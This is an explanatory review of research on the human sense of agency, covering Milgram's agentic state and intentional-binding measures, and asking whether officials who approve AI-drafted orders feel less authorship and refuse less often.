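# Reduced Sense of Agency under Orders and under Automation

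## Sense of agency, control and responsibility

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. Someone who presses a light switch and sees the room brighten normally feels that she caused it, without having to work it out. Psychologists became interested in this experience partly because it breaks down in illnesses such as schizophrenia, where a patient may feel that somebody else is producing his movements. Some have since reported that it weakens when people act on instructions, and others that it weakens when people work through highly automated machines. Together, these findings raise a concern about public offices that use AI. An official who only approves what a system has prepared may feel less like the author of the decision, and may therefore be less likely to refuse.

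An official in a benefits office, for example, might have to end a family's payments because its yearly income form, which the rules require, has not arrived. The file also holds an easily missed note that the family moved house a month before the office posted the form. The order to end the payments could come about in three ways. With a self-written order, the official reads the file, decides and writes the order herself. With a dictated order, her superior stands at her desk and dictates it, and she types what he says. With a drafted order, an AI system has gone through the file and written the order, and she presses a button marked "approve".

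In each case, the family loses the same money and the official presses the last key. She could also refuse each time, by deciding to keep the payments going, telling her superior that she will not type the order, or sending the draft back. Given the note in the file, she would have a decent reason to refuse.

### What the sense of agency is not

Whether the official feels like the author of the order is closely related to at least four other questions, and people confuse them because the answers usually agree in daily life. She had actual control if things would have gone differently had she acted differently. She contributed causally if what she did helped bring the outcome about. She is morally responsible if she deserves blame or credit for the outcome, and legally liable if a court can make her answer for it or pay.

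People can feel that they made movements they neither controlled nor caused. Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, describe an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues in which volunteers kept their arms still while another person's hands appeared where their own would normally be. When the volunteers heard each movement announced beforehand, they reported a high degree of agency over the other person's movements.

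The reverse happens in anarchic hand syndrome, which often follows damage to a part of the brain involved in planning movement. In *A Cognitive Account of Agentive Awareness*, Mylopoulos describes how the affected hand reaches for objects, grasps them and handles them accurately, while the patient is not aware of these movements as her own actions. Her motor system controls the hand, but it is much more doubtful that she controls it herself, in the sense that she could have stopped it by deciding to. The syndrome is therefore clearer evidence that skilled movement can occur without a sense of agency than that control in this fuller sense can.

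*Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016) included trials in which participants causally contributed to an outcome without controlling it. The experimenter pushed the participant's finger down on the space bar at a moment the participant could not predict, and a tone followed.

Moral responsibility and legal liability can each occur without the other just as easily, as in the benefits office example. If the note about the family's move reached the file a day after the order went out, the office may have to repay the money even though nobody there did anything blameworthy. If instead the official saw the note and pressed "approve" anyway, she deserves blame but may well face no personal legal consequences.

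The relation between responsibility and felt authorship is more contested. *The Senses of Agency and Ownership*, a review of the field, treats the sense of agency as the basis of moral responsibility and guilt, provided the term is taken widely enough to include the purpose for which someone presses a button. Caspar and colleagues, who reported a weaker sense of agency in people acting on orders, write that informed, rational people should know that they remain responsible even if they have hardly any experience of agency at the moment of acting. They add that this finding does not legitimate the Nuremberg defence of having only obeyed orders. The two positions are compatible if felt authorship explains why human beings have a notion of responsibility at all, while a verdict on a particular person depends on what she knew and could have done. On that reading, evidence that the official felt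 little authorship over the drafted order would not excuse her, but the weakness of that feeling would still matter if it changed what she did.

The difference between feeling in control and being in control also matters to anyone who designs the official's screen. Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014), in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, quote a well-known rule of interface design that a system should support "an internal locus of control", because users want to feel that they are in charge. A designer could satisfy that wish with a prominent button and a confirmation message without giving the official any more power over the result.

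Even when agency is distinguished from these related concepts, researchers use the term in different ways. *The psychology of volition* (2013) lists several uses. Some authors mean the decision whether to act, the sensation of authorship, or the inference that one was in control, while many others mean the link between an action and its effect on the world. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (Kong, 2026) divides much the same material into three levels. Decision-level agency is the experience of originating and committing to a decision, which a person can have without moving. Action-level agency concerns the movement of the body, and outcome-level agency concerns the effects of that movement. According to Kong, most experiments study outcomes, some study movements, and few have tried to measure the decision level on its own.

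This sorting is useful for the official because her three orders differ mainly in who decided, and barely in their movements or in what happens to the family. Kong is concerned that generative AI influences people when they are deciding, before any action begins.

### The feeling and the judgement of agency

Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen argued in 2008 that the sense of agency has two levels that work separately. The feeling of agency registers automatically, and without concepts, whether one is the agent. When the official presses the last key and the words "order sent" appear, she will have some immediate impression of having sent the order. The judgement of agency is a belief about who performed the action, such as the one she will rely on when the family's lawyer asks her in the spring whether she stopped the payments. The judgement usually starts from the feeling, but it also draws on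 context, background beliefs and social norms.

In 2008 they used this distinction to argue against a standard theory, the comparator model, which they thought could explain neither level. By 2013 Synofzik and colleagues thought the model might explain the basic feeling, though not the judgement, and that Wegner's rival theory dealt mainly with judgements and could not explain the feeling. According to the comparator model, the brain uses a copy of each motor command to predict what the movement will feel and look like, then compares the prediction with what the senses report. A match registers as "I did that" and a mismatch as something from outside. This process is quick, which suits a feeling, but it cannot settle whether the official or her superior ended the payments. Wegner's theory treats the experience of agency as an inference that a person draws around and after the event. She feels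 most strongly that she caused something when she sees no other cause, had thought of it beforehand, and finds that it fits her plan. Such an inference suits a considered judgement, but it is slow and easily misled, and it requires concepts that a cricket presumably lacks, although a cricket can tell its own sounds from others.

The 2008 proposal was that the feeling of agency arises from several cues that the brain weighs together, and that conceptual thought then turns the result into a judgement. Five years later, Synofzik and colleagues proposed that the brain weighs each cue by its reliability in the situation. Signals from the person's own motor system normally count for most because they are fast and precise. When they are weak or missing, the brain relies on outside cues, such as the result of the action or a hint given beforehand. The *Commentary on Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen*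 (2009) instead defends the comparator model and reinterprets some of the evidence against it, including the case of a patient known as G.L., as evidence in its favour.

That dispute is about the mechanism, while the distinction itself is in general use. It applies to the official in two ways. First, her feeling of agency attaches to events within a moment of the key press, which she can predict well from her own movement. Her motor system cannot predict what happens to a family's bank account three weeks later, so if the weighing account is right, whatever sense she has of having ended the payments must come largely from outside cues, such as who proposed the order, who else was involved and what her office expects of her. Second, the two levels can vary independently. An official might feel entirely in command of the keyboard and still sincerely say that the decision was not hers. She might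 also say so because it is convenient, so many researchers look for signs of agency that do not depend on asking.

### Milgram's agentic state

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran experiments at Yale, still much disputed, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give a protesting stranger what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks. In *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram tried to explain why so many of them continued. He proposed that a person under authority enters an "agentic state", in which he sees himself as "an agent for carrying out another person's wishes". The opposite state is autonomy, in which he sees himself as acting on his own, and the move from autonomy into the agentic state is called the agentic shift.

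Milgram defined the agentic state in two ways. In engineering terms, it occurs when a self-regulating unit changes internally so that it can work under control from above, as when a landing pilot hands over control to the tower. In subjective terms, it occurs when a person defines himself in a way that leaves him open to regulation by someone of higher status, and stops regarding himself as responsible for his actions. To enter this state, he must first perceive a legitimate authority and see himself as part of its domain, so a spectator at a parade does not turn left when the colonel shouts. The order must also make some sense coming from that authority, so a captain may send a soldier into danger but may not order him to embrace his girlfriend.

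Milgram thought the most far-reaching consequence was that the person feels responsible to the authority but no longer for the content of what the authority prescribes. The person takes pride or shame in how well they carry out the orders. If the official typing the dictated order is in this state, she will worry about spelling the family's name correctly and about whether her superior finds her slow. She may still care about the family. Many of Milgram's volunteers were visibly distressed, and he took every sign of strain as evidence that the shift was only partial.

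Two of Milgram's distinctions matter for orders drafted by AI. He held that the agentic state makes obedience more likely but is not the same as obedience, and that someone can be in it without ever receiving a command. He also distinguished a command, which defines an action and insists that the person carry it out, from a request, which only defines the action. A drafted order defines an action, but whether an "approve" button adds any insistence depends a good deal on the office where it is used.

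Milgram sometimes shortened "agentic state" to "state of agency", by which he meant acting as someone else's agent. Current psychologists use "sense of agency" to mean nearly the opposite, the experience of being the one who acts. A person deep in Milgram's state of agency should, if anything, have a low sense of agency.

Milgram's claim is about how people see their role. His evidence was what his volunteers did and what they told him, typically that they would not have given the shocks had it been up to them. He supposed that some neural change lay underneath, but said that specifying it was beyond the technical skill of his time. His theory does not address the perception of time. Caspar and colleagues introduced intentional binding, the perceived shortening of the time between a voluntary action and its effect, to test whether people under orders experience less agency. By 2024, researchers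 routinely treated Milgram's claim as one about the sense of agency. *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time between own action* (Akyüz, Marien and colleagues, 2024) presents his concept from the start as the idea that obedience reduces the sense of agency.

The translation is reasonable, and Milgram came close to it himself when he wrote that people feel responsible only for behaviour that seems to them to flow from the self. But seeing oneself as an instrument of someone else's wishes is different from feeling little control. An orchestral violinist knows she is following the conductor's wishes and still feels that every bow stroke is her own. A man working alone at a computer that responds two seconds late feels hardly in control, though he is not carrying out anyone else's wishes.

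### The argument in five premises

The worry about the drafted order has often been a matter of suggestion. Akyüz and colleagues remark in passing that online systems "driven by algorithms" can restrict what users may choose and so may cause agentic shifts. Milgram, too, thought that his finding reached past direct orders. In Milgram's essay *The Perils of Obedience* he remarks how easily a person ignores responsibility when he is only an intermediate link in a chain of actions, which is a fair description of someone who approves drafts all day. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

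1. The measures that psychologists use do track the sense of agency.
2. Following orders lowers a person's sense of agency.
3. Operating an automated system lowers it.
4. Approving an action that an AI has drafted is like following an order, or like operating an automated system, or like both.
5. A person whose sense of agency is lower is less likely to refuse.

The official is therefore less likely to refuse the drafted order than she would be to decide against ending the payments if she were writing the order herself.

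The second and third premises depend on the first, because laboratories have mostly recorded estimates of short intervals and answers on rating scales. They do not depend on each other, so if approval resembles only one of the two situations, the argument does not need the premise about the other. The fourth applies results from people pressing keys in experiments to an official with a file in front of her. The fifth is the only premise about conduct. Caspar and colleagues offered a version of it as a conjecture, that one mechanism may both weaken the experience of agency under orders and make people more willing to comply. To draw support from Milgram, the argument must also equate the shift he described with a fall in felt authorship.

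The conclusion could be true even if the argument fails. The official might let the drafted order through because she has two hundred more to review that day, or because the system has been right every time she checked, and still feel as much the author of the order as she ever did.

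## How the sense of agency is measured

Since 2002, psychologists who want a sign of agency that does not depend on asking have looked mostly at the perception of time.

### The clock method

Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) published the first journal article on intentional binding, *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*. They borrowed a device that Wilhelm Wundt developed in the 1880s to study attention and Benjamin Libet used a century later to ask people when they first became aware of intending to move. Participants watch a hand sweep round a clock face on a screen once every 2.56 seconds and report where it was when some event occurred. The hand moves at a constant speed, so its position can be converted into a time. On a sixty-minute face, the gap between minute marks represents about 43 milliseconds (ms).

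Nine volunteers took part. In one block of forty trials they pressed a key whenever they liked, nothing followed, and they reported when they had pressed it. In another block they only listened for a tone and reported when it sounded. These two baseline blocks show how far off people are about each event on its own. In two further blocks the key press set off the tone 250 ms later, and the volunteers reported the time of the press in one block and the time of the tone in the other. The calculation has two steps:

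judgement error = reported time − actual time

shift = error when action and tone occur together − error when the event occurs alone

A shift is positive if people felt the event later than when it occurred alone, and negative if they felt it earlier. On average, the volunteers placed a lone key press 6 ms too late and a press followed by a tone 21 ms too late, a shift of 21 − 6 = +15 ms. They placed a lone tone 15 ms too late, but a tone that they had caused 31 ms too early, a shift of −31 − 15 = −46 ms. The press and the tone therefore seemed closer together than they were. The 250 ms delay between them felt like 250 − 15 − 46 = 189 ms, about a quarter shorter.

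Haggard and colleagues then replaced the key press with a movement that the volunteers had not chosen. A magnetic pulse to the part of the brain that drives the hand made the hand twitch, and the tone followed 250 ms later. As a further check, they aimed the pulse at a different part of the brain, where it made an audible click but no movement. The errors and shifts, in milliseconds, were:

| What came before the tone | Event judged | Error alone | Error together | Shift |
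|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | Key press | +6 | +21 | +15 |
| | Tone | +15 | −31 | −46 |
| Involuntary twitch | Twitch | +83 | +56 | −27 |
| | Tone | +15 | +46 | +31 |
| Click without movement | Click | +32 | +25 | −7 |
| | Tone | +15 | +7 | −8 |

After a twitch, both shifts were in the opposite direction, and the same calculation gives a felt interval of 308 ms. After a click, it gives 249 ms, almost exactly the real delay. Haggard and colleagues speculated that the longer felt interval after a twitch might be how it feels to disown an event.

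The pattern of shifts is more reliable than the individual numbers. Single judgements varied around their averages with standard deviations of 57 to 89 ms, more than any of the shifts, and the significant statistical test was for the crossover between voluntary and involuntary movement. The volunteers also chose when to press but could not foresee the twitch, which *Intentional Binding* (Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues, 2023) treats as a possible confound. Haggard and colleagues took attention most seriously as a rival explanation. People tend to perceive an event they are attending to as earlier than it was, so someone who has just pressed a key might listen harder for the tone and hear it early. Haggard and colleagues replied that recent estimates put this bias at only about 12 ms, and that it should also have appeared when the tone followed the click.

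In a second experiment, twelve students judged only the time of the tone, which followed their key press after 250, 450 or 650 ms. When the delay stayed the same throughout a block, the judged time shifted by −97, −35 and −11 ms respectively. When the delay varied from trial to trial, the shifts were −32, +4 and +16 ms. Binding measured with the clock therefore depended on the tone coming soon and at a predictable time.

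Han, Steinborn and Cao (2026), in *Decoding time from space*, list many biases of the clock method. People remember a moving object as slightly further along its path than it was, which pushes reports forward. A key press usually lasts more than 200 ms, and people differ over which moment of it they count as the press. Baseline errors vary as a result. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* reports an online experiment in which 76 participants placed a lone key press 52 ms too early, whereas the volunteers in the 2002 study placed it 6 ms too late. Subtracting the baseline removes such biases only if they are equally large in both blocks. Ivanof (2021), in a doctoral thesis, found that the speed and radius of the clock significantly changed how much binding people showed, so scores from different clocks are hard to compare.

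Many researchers add the two shifts into one "composite" score, which would be 15 + 46 = 61 ms for the voluntary key press. *Beyond the "urge to move"* has caveats about this practice. One reason for caution is that the two shifts can change separately. *Intentional Binding and the Sense of Agency* (Moore and Obhi, 2012) describes an experiment in which researchers used magnetic stimulation to suppress a brain area involved in preparing self-chosen actions. This significantly reduced the shift of the tone but not the shift of the press.

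### Estimating and reproducing the interval

In a 2002 study, each volunteer watched a dial for 160 trials, in four blocks, to produce a single composite score. An official could not do that while reading a family's file, so most researchers who study agency in practical tasks instead ask participants to estimate the interval between an action and its outcome.

In interval estimation, the participant guesses the delay between the action and its effect in milliseconds. Caspar and colleagues, for their experiments on orders, used real delays of 200, 500 and 800 ms in random order. They told participants that the delay could be anything up to a second, and asked them to use the whole range and avoid round numbers. They also excluded people whose guesses did not rise with the real delay, which removed two of the sixty participants in their first experiment. The formula is:

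binding = mean estimate in the control condition − mean estimate in the test condition

In an invented example, the real delay is 500 ms. A participant estimates it at 470 ms on average when the experimenter pushes her finger down and at 400 ms when she chooses to press the key. Binding is the difference, 470 − 400 = 70 ms. If she estimates 440 ms when instructed to press the key, binding falls to 30 ms, and a researcher would say that the instruction had lowered her sense of agency.

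The formula does not include the real delay, so a participant's habit of always guessing low cancels out. The control condition matters more, because without it the researcher would have found a 40 ms gap between free and instructed presses but would not have known whether free choice had shortened the perceived interval or instruction had lengthened it.

In interval reproduction, participants reproduce a delay instead of estimating it as a number. In *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency*, Dewey and Knoblich (2014) had 78 people in Budapest press a key that set off a tone after 200, 400 or 1,200 ms, then hold down the space bar for as long as the delay had seemed to last. In the control condition, the computer played two tones and participants reproduced the gap between them. They held the bar for less time after their own key presses than in the control condition. This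 difference grew with the delay, whereas with the clock method it had shrunk. The calculation is the same as for numerical estimates, but uses the hold time. Gutzeit and colleagues report that reproduction is about as accurate and precise as verbal or visual estimation for short intervals.

The advantage of interval estimates over the clock for applied work is clearest in a flight simulation by Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*. Thirteen people without flying expertise supervised an aircraft and changed its heading when another aircraft got in the way. After each manoeuvre they estimated, on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds, how long the system had taken to report whether the conflict was resolved. The real delays ran up to 2,250 ms, nearly a full turn of the clock. Researchers cannot recognise an error of more than half a turn on the clock,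 because they have to assume that the participant is off by the shorter way round. The estimates needed only 36 trials per person, and participants could keep their eyes on the aircraft.

Limerick and colleagues add that binding is useful for studying computer interfaces because it measures the degree of agency rather than giving a yes or no, and because it works at intervals of less than a second, the time scale of most clicks and key presses.

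Interval estimation is more convenient than the clock method but less precise. Siebertz and Jansen (2022), in *Diverging implicit measurement of sense of agency*, used both methods with the same participants. The clock scores were more reliable, as Han and colleagues report, and the two sets of scores did not appear to correlate. Part of the reason may be that participants judge when something happened in the clock method and how long something lasted in interval estimation. The lower reliability of interval estimation matters in a study like the flight simulation, where each person gave only three estimates for each combination of delay and automation level.

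### Asking people directly

Explicit measures are even easier to collect, but studies ask different questions. Dewey and Knoblich asked participants how confident they were, on a nine-point scale, that their key presses had produced the tones. Berberian and colleagues asked after each block of nine trials how strongly people felt they had caused the manoeuvre, on a scale from 0 to 3. Caspar and colleagues asked participants at the end of the session how responsible they had felt in each condition, from 0 to 100. Other researchers ask how much control a person felt.

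The official could answer each of these questions about the drafted order differently. She might be certain that her key press sent it, feel fairly well in control because she could have sent it back, and still feel only half responsible because the system did the reading. A low responsibility rating is therefore weak evidence about control, and a high causation rating may show only that she knows what the button does. The timing of the questions also matters, because someone who rates every condition at the end of a session is working from memory and can see which contrasts interest the experimenter.

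There is a more serious reason to distrust self-reports when harm is involved. A person who has hurt somebody on instruction may avoid blame or punishment by saying that she hardly felt like the agent. Caspar and colleagues give this as a reason for measuring perceived time instead. They also mention two biases that require no dishonesty. People want to look good to others, and they want to reconcile what they have done with their view of themselves, which is easier if the act was not really theirs. An official whose order has just left a family without money is under both pressures, unlike a volunteer who has set off a harmless tone.

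*Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* raises two further problems. Participants may give the answer they think the experimenter expects, and reflecting on their agency may change the unreflective feeling that the researcher wanted to measure.

Estimates of perceived time are harder to slant deliberately, because people cannot easily make themselves look innocent if they do not know which answer would do that. In an experiment by Ebert and Wegner, which Moore and Obhi describe, participants pushed or pulled a joystick to move a picture. They estimated shorter delays when the picture moved in the same direction as the joystick, and most did not know that their estimates differed.

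But people's beliefs can affect binding. Desantis, Roussel and Waszak had participants press a key that always caused a tone, and led them to believe on some trials that a partner would cause it. Binding was weaker on those trials than when participants believed they would cause the tone themselves. If a belief induced by an experimenter can weaken binding, a comforting belief that the official adopts on her own might too.

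Direct questions about responsibility come closer to measuring Milgram's agentic state than time estimates do, even if the answers are biased.

### The brain's response to a tone

Some researchers have looked for a measure that doesn't require participants to answer a question. One is the auditory N1, a brief negative dip in voltage that electrodes on the scalp pick up about a tenth of a second after a tone begins. Researchers average it over many trials, and a deeper dip indicates a stronger response to the sound. Caspar and colleagues treated the tone that followed each key press as the outcome of the action. They took a smaller N1 under orders to mean that the brain was processing the outcome less fully, much as it might process the result of a movement the person had not made.

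In an older line of research, a smaller N1 is a sign of agency, which is nearly the opposite interpretation. Dewey and Knoblich report in their review of earlier work that a tone people set off themselves produces a smaller N1 than the same tone played by a computer, and people also judge it to be quieter. The usual explanation, which psychologists call sensory attenuation, is that the brain predicts the sound from the motor command and damps its response to what it predicted.

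The difference in delay may reconcile the two readings. In Dewey and Knoblich's loudness test, the tone came 50 ms after the key press, while the shortest delay Caspar and colleagues used was 200 ms. Caspar and colleagues tested for attenuation, found none, and suggested that their tones came after the short period in which it operates. If they are right, the meaning of a smaller N1 depends on the control conditions. In their control conditions, the N1 was smaller when the experimenter moved the participant's finger than when the participant moved it, which supports their reading, but the difference was not statistically significant.

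Two other findings are reasons for caution. In one study that Dewey and Knoblich cite, a different brain response, the P3a, varied with people's explicit judgements of agency, but the N1 did not. In Dewey and Knoblich's own loudness test, only participants who had already done the interval task heard the tones they produced as quieter. A smaller N1 could also mean that the person was paying less attention to the tone.

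### Why binding occurs

An explanation of binding should cover how an interval comes to feel shorter and what information the brain uses to judge that an action and an event belong together.

A common model of why the interval feels short assumes an internal pacemaker that emits pulses and a counter that adds them up. If the pacemaker slows down after a voluntary action, fewer pulses fit into the interval and it seems shorter. Wenke and Haggard tested this by delivering pairs of shocks between a movement and the tone that followed it. A slower pacemaker should make two shocks harder to tell apart. Participants did find this harder after a voluntary movement than after a passive one, but only when the shocks came early in the interval. This suggests that the pacemaker slows briefly and then speeds up to compensate.

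Moore and Obhi advise caution, because the brain can also shift the perceived time of an event directly. In an experiment by Stetson, Montague and Eagleman, people got used to a fixed delay between their key press and a flash. When the flash then came sooner than usual, they sometimes perceived it as happening before they pressed the key.

Haggard and colleagues favoured prediction as the explanation for binding. In their account, the motor command carries a forecast of its effect, as in the comparator model, and the brain draws the action and the forecast effect together. A finger twitch caused by a magnetic pulse involves no such command, which would explain why binding disappeared. In a later experiment, Haggard and Clark had volunteers prepare a key press and, on some trials, triggered the same movement with a pulse. Binding weakened on those trials, although the volunteers had intended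 to press and the tone followed as usual. Engbert and Wohlschläger found that people felt their key press as later, and so closer to the tone, when a tone followed on 80 per cent of trials rather than 20 per cent. This held even on trials where no tone came.

Wegner's theory suggests that the sense of agency comes instead from an inference the person draws after the effect has occurred. Moore and Haggard separated this inference from prediction by having a key press produce a tone 75 per cent of the time in one condition and 50 per cent in another. On trials without a tone, people perceived the press as later in the 75 per cent condition, which only their expectation of a tone could explain. In the 50 per cent condition, where they had little basis for expecting a tone, they perceived the press as later when the tone sounded than when it did not. Since the tone came after the press, it must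 have changed the perceived time of the press in retrospect. Both processes therefore contribute. However, expectation had a measurable effect only when the press on the previous trial had produced a tone, so people seem to keep relearning what their actions do.

Synofzik and colleagues proposed that the sense of agency in general depends on weighing several cues, and this account is compatible with both results. Moore, Wegner and Haggard played a high or low tone as a hint before a movement that then produced a high or low tone. Participants judged the interval between movement and tone to be shorter when the hint matched the outcome, and the hint made more difference when the movement was passive than when it was voluntary. This would be expected if outside cues count most when motor signals are missing.

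Research on schizophrenia supports this. Voss and colleagues, whose study Moore and Obhi discuss, found that patients expected the tone just as strongly whether it followed their action on half or three quarters of the trials, so their predictions carried little information. The tone's actual arrival affected their sense of timing more than it affected other people's.

Some researchers think that binding occurs whenever people perceive one event as causing another, whether or not the cause is a voluntary action. Moore and Obhi respond that the evidence suggests binding requires both a causal link and an intention.

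The accounts imply different results for the official's three orders. In each case she presses the same key, and the words "order sent" follow after the same short, predictable delay. If binding depended on motor prediction alone, it should be equally strong for the self-written, dictated and drafted orders. If the brain weighs several cues, her knowledge that someone or something else decided on the order could weaken binding, as the belief about the partner did. But her motor signals are intact and reliable in all three cases, so the effect should be modest unless the other cues are strong.

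## Does intentional binding measure agency?

The first premise of the argument is true only if binding rises and falls with the sense of agency. The 2002 experiment seemed to show that it does, because the interval felt shorter after a voluntary key press and longer after a twitch. But besides being intentional, the press caused the tone and was predictable, and the twitch was neither predictable nor the cause of the tone. Some psychologists think that binding reflects one of these other differences, in which case it could decrease without anyone feeling less like an agent.

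### Causes that nobody intends

The causal explanation of binding goes back to David Hume, who held that people never perceive causation directly but infer it from cues, including how closely one event follows another. Buehner argues that people also infer closeness in time from causation. Causes usually come shortly before their effects, so a person who knows that one event caused another has some reason to think the gap between them was short. On his account, because people judge time imprecisely, the brain shortens its estimate of the gap. If this is right, someone who only watches a machine press a key should also show binding.

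Buehner (2012), in *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future*, tested this with a light that flashed 500, 900 or 1,300 ms after an earlier event. Participants had to press a button at the moment they expected the flash, so they should press earlier if the interval felt shorter. In one condition, they triggered the flash themselves by pressing a key. In another, a machine pressed the key with a lever, supposedly at random times. The experimenter actually controlled the machine with a remote hidden in a pocket, and no participant noticed. In the third condition, a signal light came on before the flash but did not cause it.

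The 46 participants responded 27 ms early on average when they had pressed the key themselves, 36 ms early when the machine had pressed it, and 6 ms late after the signal light. But they had started the machine by hand on each trial, so some of their own agency might have remained in the machine condition. Buehner therefore repeated the experiment with 40 people and added a starting key press to the other two conditions. The averages were then 29, 45 and 11 ms early, in the same order. In both experiments, people responded significantly earlier after a cause than after a mere signal, and their responses did not differ significantly between their own key presses and the machine's.

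Buehner concluded that binding does not require intention. He had already argued, from experiments with Humphreys, that intention is not enough either, because an intentional action produces no binding unless it causes the later event. In their *Causal Binding of Actions to Their Effects* (2009), people behaved as though less time passed before a stimulus they had caused than before one they had not caused, although both were equally predictable and came after the same interval.

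These experiments do not rule out that intention adds something on top of causation. A non-significant difference between hand and machine is weak evidence that the two are equal, and Buehner measured when people expected an event, whereas studies of agency mostly measure how long an interval felt. Buehner's *Awareness of voluntary and involuntary causal actions and their outcomes* (2015) comes closer to the original experiment. He went back to the clock method but replaced the magnetic pulse with a machine that made participants press the key involuntarily, so that this movement also caused the tone. According to Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2023), in *No Evidence in Favour of the Existence of 'Intentional' Binding*, binding was weaker after the involuntary press than after a voluntary one, but still significant. So causation produced part of the effect, and the rest could be due to intention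 or to timing, since participants still knew when they would press the key themselves but not when the machine would make them press it.

### Knowing when the movement will come

In 2019, Kirsch, Kunde and Herbort used the clock method and made involuntary movements as predictable as voluntary ones, and found the same amount of binding for both. Nolden and colleagues had also matched predictability in 2012, using a different timing task, and found stronger binding for voluntary movements when the interval was 600 ms but not when it was 250 ms. For the involuntary movements in their study, the keyboard popped upwards to move the finger, which does not feel much like pressing a key.

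Kong and colleagues made the same comparison with interval estimates, the method most of the applied studies use. In each trial, a cross disappeared from a screen to signal that the first event was coming. Participants then pressed a key when they liked, or an experimenter pushed their finger down on it at about the time people typically press, or they simply saw or heard a first event. The second event, a tone in one experiment and a light bulb turning on in the other, followed 150, 450 or 750 ms later. Each experiment had 43 participants.

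When the second event was a tone, the average interval estimates were 287 ms after a voluntary press, 303 ms after a pushed finger and 336 ms after an external event. For the light bulb they were 245, 238 and 274 ms. Both kinds of movement shortened the estimated interval relative to an external event, but voluntary movement had little or no advantage over passive movement. Kong and colleagues assessed this advantage with Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit the hypothesis of an effect than the hypothesis of no effect. By convention, a value above 3 is substantial evidence for an effect, a value below a third is substantial evidence against one, and anything between is inconclusive. The Bayes factor was 0.15 with the light, which is evidence against an advantage, and 0.82 with the tone, which is inconclusive.

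The tone result therefore does not rule out a small effect of intention, and most binding experiments use tones. Kong and colleagues did not preregister the study, and they enlarged the sample after finding no effect in their first 24 participants, so they relied on Bayes factors instead of ordinary significance tests. However, their criticism of the usual control condition does not depend on their results. In earlier experiments, including the study of orders by Caspar and colleagues, participants could not predict when the experimenter's push would come. Some of the difference in binding between a free key press and a push may therefore come from predictability.

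### The virtual hand

Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional binding without intentional action*, studied binding when people see a hand movement but do not make it. According to a post by members of the team on the blog NeuroBanter (2019), volunteers wore a virtual-reality headset and saw a virtual hand where their own hand lay on a table. In the active condition they pressed a virtual button and felt a touch on the finger. In the "fake hand" condition the virtual hand moved and pressed the button while their real hand stayed still, and they felt the same touch. In the "no hand" condition the button went down by itself. A tone followed every press, and the volunteers estimated the delay.

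Participants estimated shorter intervals in the active and fake-hand conditions than in the no-hand condition. The Bayesian analysis favoured no difference between the active and fake-hand conditions. Even so, people in a follow-up experiment reported more agency over the active presses than over the fake ones. Suzuki and colleagues concluded that binding results from the brain joining related sights, sounds and touches into one causal event, and need not involve intention or agency.

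Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding – Is it just causal binding?*, could not reproduce the central result. They ran three experiments of 26 people each, with real delays of 200, 400 and 800 ms. In the first they kept the delay constant for a run of trials. In the second they mixed the delays at random, as Suzuki and colleagues had, and in the third they also showed each participant recordings of his or her own hand movements, again as in the original. The average estimates, in milliseconds, were:

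| Experiment | Active press | Fake hand | No hand | Active against fake: difference | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant delays | 271 | 335 | 308 | 64 | 3,194 |
| Mixed delays | 315 | 351 | 346 | 36 | 9.5 |
| Mixed delays, own movements | 378 | 410 | 411 | 32 | 4.1 |

The active press shortened the perceived interval every time. The button went down and a tone followed in all three conditions, so a causal link between the two cannot explain the difference. Wiesing and Zimmermann concluded that binding does depend on intention.

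They have not explained why their results differ from the earlier ones. They first suspected that people's guesses in the original study had drifted towards the average delay and hidden the effect. Constant delays should have reduced this drift, but they found no significant reduction when they compared their first two experiments. They also suggest that the earlier team's hand-tracking device was less precise, which may have blurred the moment of the press in the active and fake-hand conditions.

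Even if the newer results are right, the active condition differs from the fake-hand condition in two ways. The participant intends the press, and her hand really moves, which produces sensations in her muscles and joints. Kong and colleagues kept the sensation of movement by pushing the finger, and found little or no effect of intention. The two teams' results are therefore compatible if the interval shortens mostly because the hand moves.

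Some evidence from the clock method points to intention more directly. Gutzeit and colleagues cite an experiment by Lush and others in which participants pressed a key either voluntarily or because of a suggestion, given under hypnosis, that made the movement feel involuntary. Binding was stronger for voluntary presses than for suggested presses or passive movements. In the suggested presses, the finger still moved and caused the tone, so neither causation nor the sensation of movement readily explains their weaker binding. However, a movement that seems to happen by itself may also be harder to anticipate.

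Borhani and colleagues, in *Choosing, Doing, and Controlling* (2017), varied choice and movement separately. Participants received painful heat or mild electrical stimulation, either stronger or weaker, after a movement. They either chose the strength or followed an instruction, and they either moved actively or were moved. The movement caused the stimulus in all four combinations, so if binding differs between free and instructed choice in a design like this, causation alone is a poor explanation. The comparison between free and instructed choice also matters most for the official, who presses the same key whether or not the decision was hers.

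### When ratings and binding disagree

Another way to test the first premise is to ask people how much control or responsibility they felt and check whether their ratings correlate with binding. Dewey and Knoblich compared their participants' interval reproductions, confidence ratings and loudness judgements, and found no correlation between them. Other researchers have found that binding and ratings do correlate, but a good measure of agency should show this more consistently.

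Gutzeit and colleagues looked for the reason in the control conditions. They had 40 people press a key that turned a small picture yellow after 300, 500 or 700 ms and then reproduce the delay. In the control condition, participants only watched a picture appear and change colour. Participants underestimated the delay by 149 ms after pressing the key and by 79 ms after watching, and this difference is a standard binding effect. They rated their feeling of responsibility for the change at an average of 74 out of 100 after pressing the key and 11 after watching.

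A second group of 40 pressed a key in both conditions. In the new control condition, the key belonged to a picture that had already been changing colour at random, and the picture changed once more after the press. People did not feel that they had caused this change, and rated their responsibility for it at 26, compared with 79 for the picture they turned yellow. But they underestimated the delay by 143 ms in the control condition and by 131 ms when they turned the picture yellow, so the binding effect had vanished, although people still felt much less responsible in the control condition. The data fitted the hypothesis of no difference in binding about seven times better than they fitted an effect of the usual size.

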